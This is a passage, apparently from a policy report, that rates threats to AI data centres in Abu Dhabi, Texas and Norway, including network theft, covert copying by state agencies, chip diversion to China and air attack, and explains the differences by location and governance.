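| Theft over a network by a capable state | High | High | High |
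| Secret copying by the host's own agencies | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Installed chips moved to China | Low | Low | Low to moderate |
| Remote use by a disguised Chinese customer | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate to high |
| Air attack | Very low | Low | High while the conflict with Iran lasts |

Abu Dhabi is rated higher than Texas or Norway for secret copying because it lacks their checks on government. A developer in Texas could take the government to court, and in Norway, which is rated low despite its oil, a committee appointed by parliament oversees the secret services. Rentier theory explains Abu Dhabi's rating better than any other entry in the table. A "low" rating does not mean secret copying is impossible, since American and Norwegian agencies have broken their own rules before.

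Abu Dhabi's ratings for diversion are higher mainly because BIS has less reach there and G42's customers are harder for outsiders to identify. The difference is small for installed racks, which are hard to remove unnoticed anywhere.

Location makes the most difference to the risk of air attack. Abu Dhabi is about 250 kilometres from the Iranian coast. Narvik is less than 500 kilometres from Russia, a far stronger military power than Iran, but it looks safer because Norway belongs to NATO and an attack would risk war with the whole alliance. For a site in Texas, individuals are the greater threat. In 2021 a Texan received a ten-year sentence for plotting to blow up an Amazon data centre in Virginia, after he tried to buy explosives from an undercover FBI agent.
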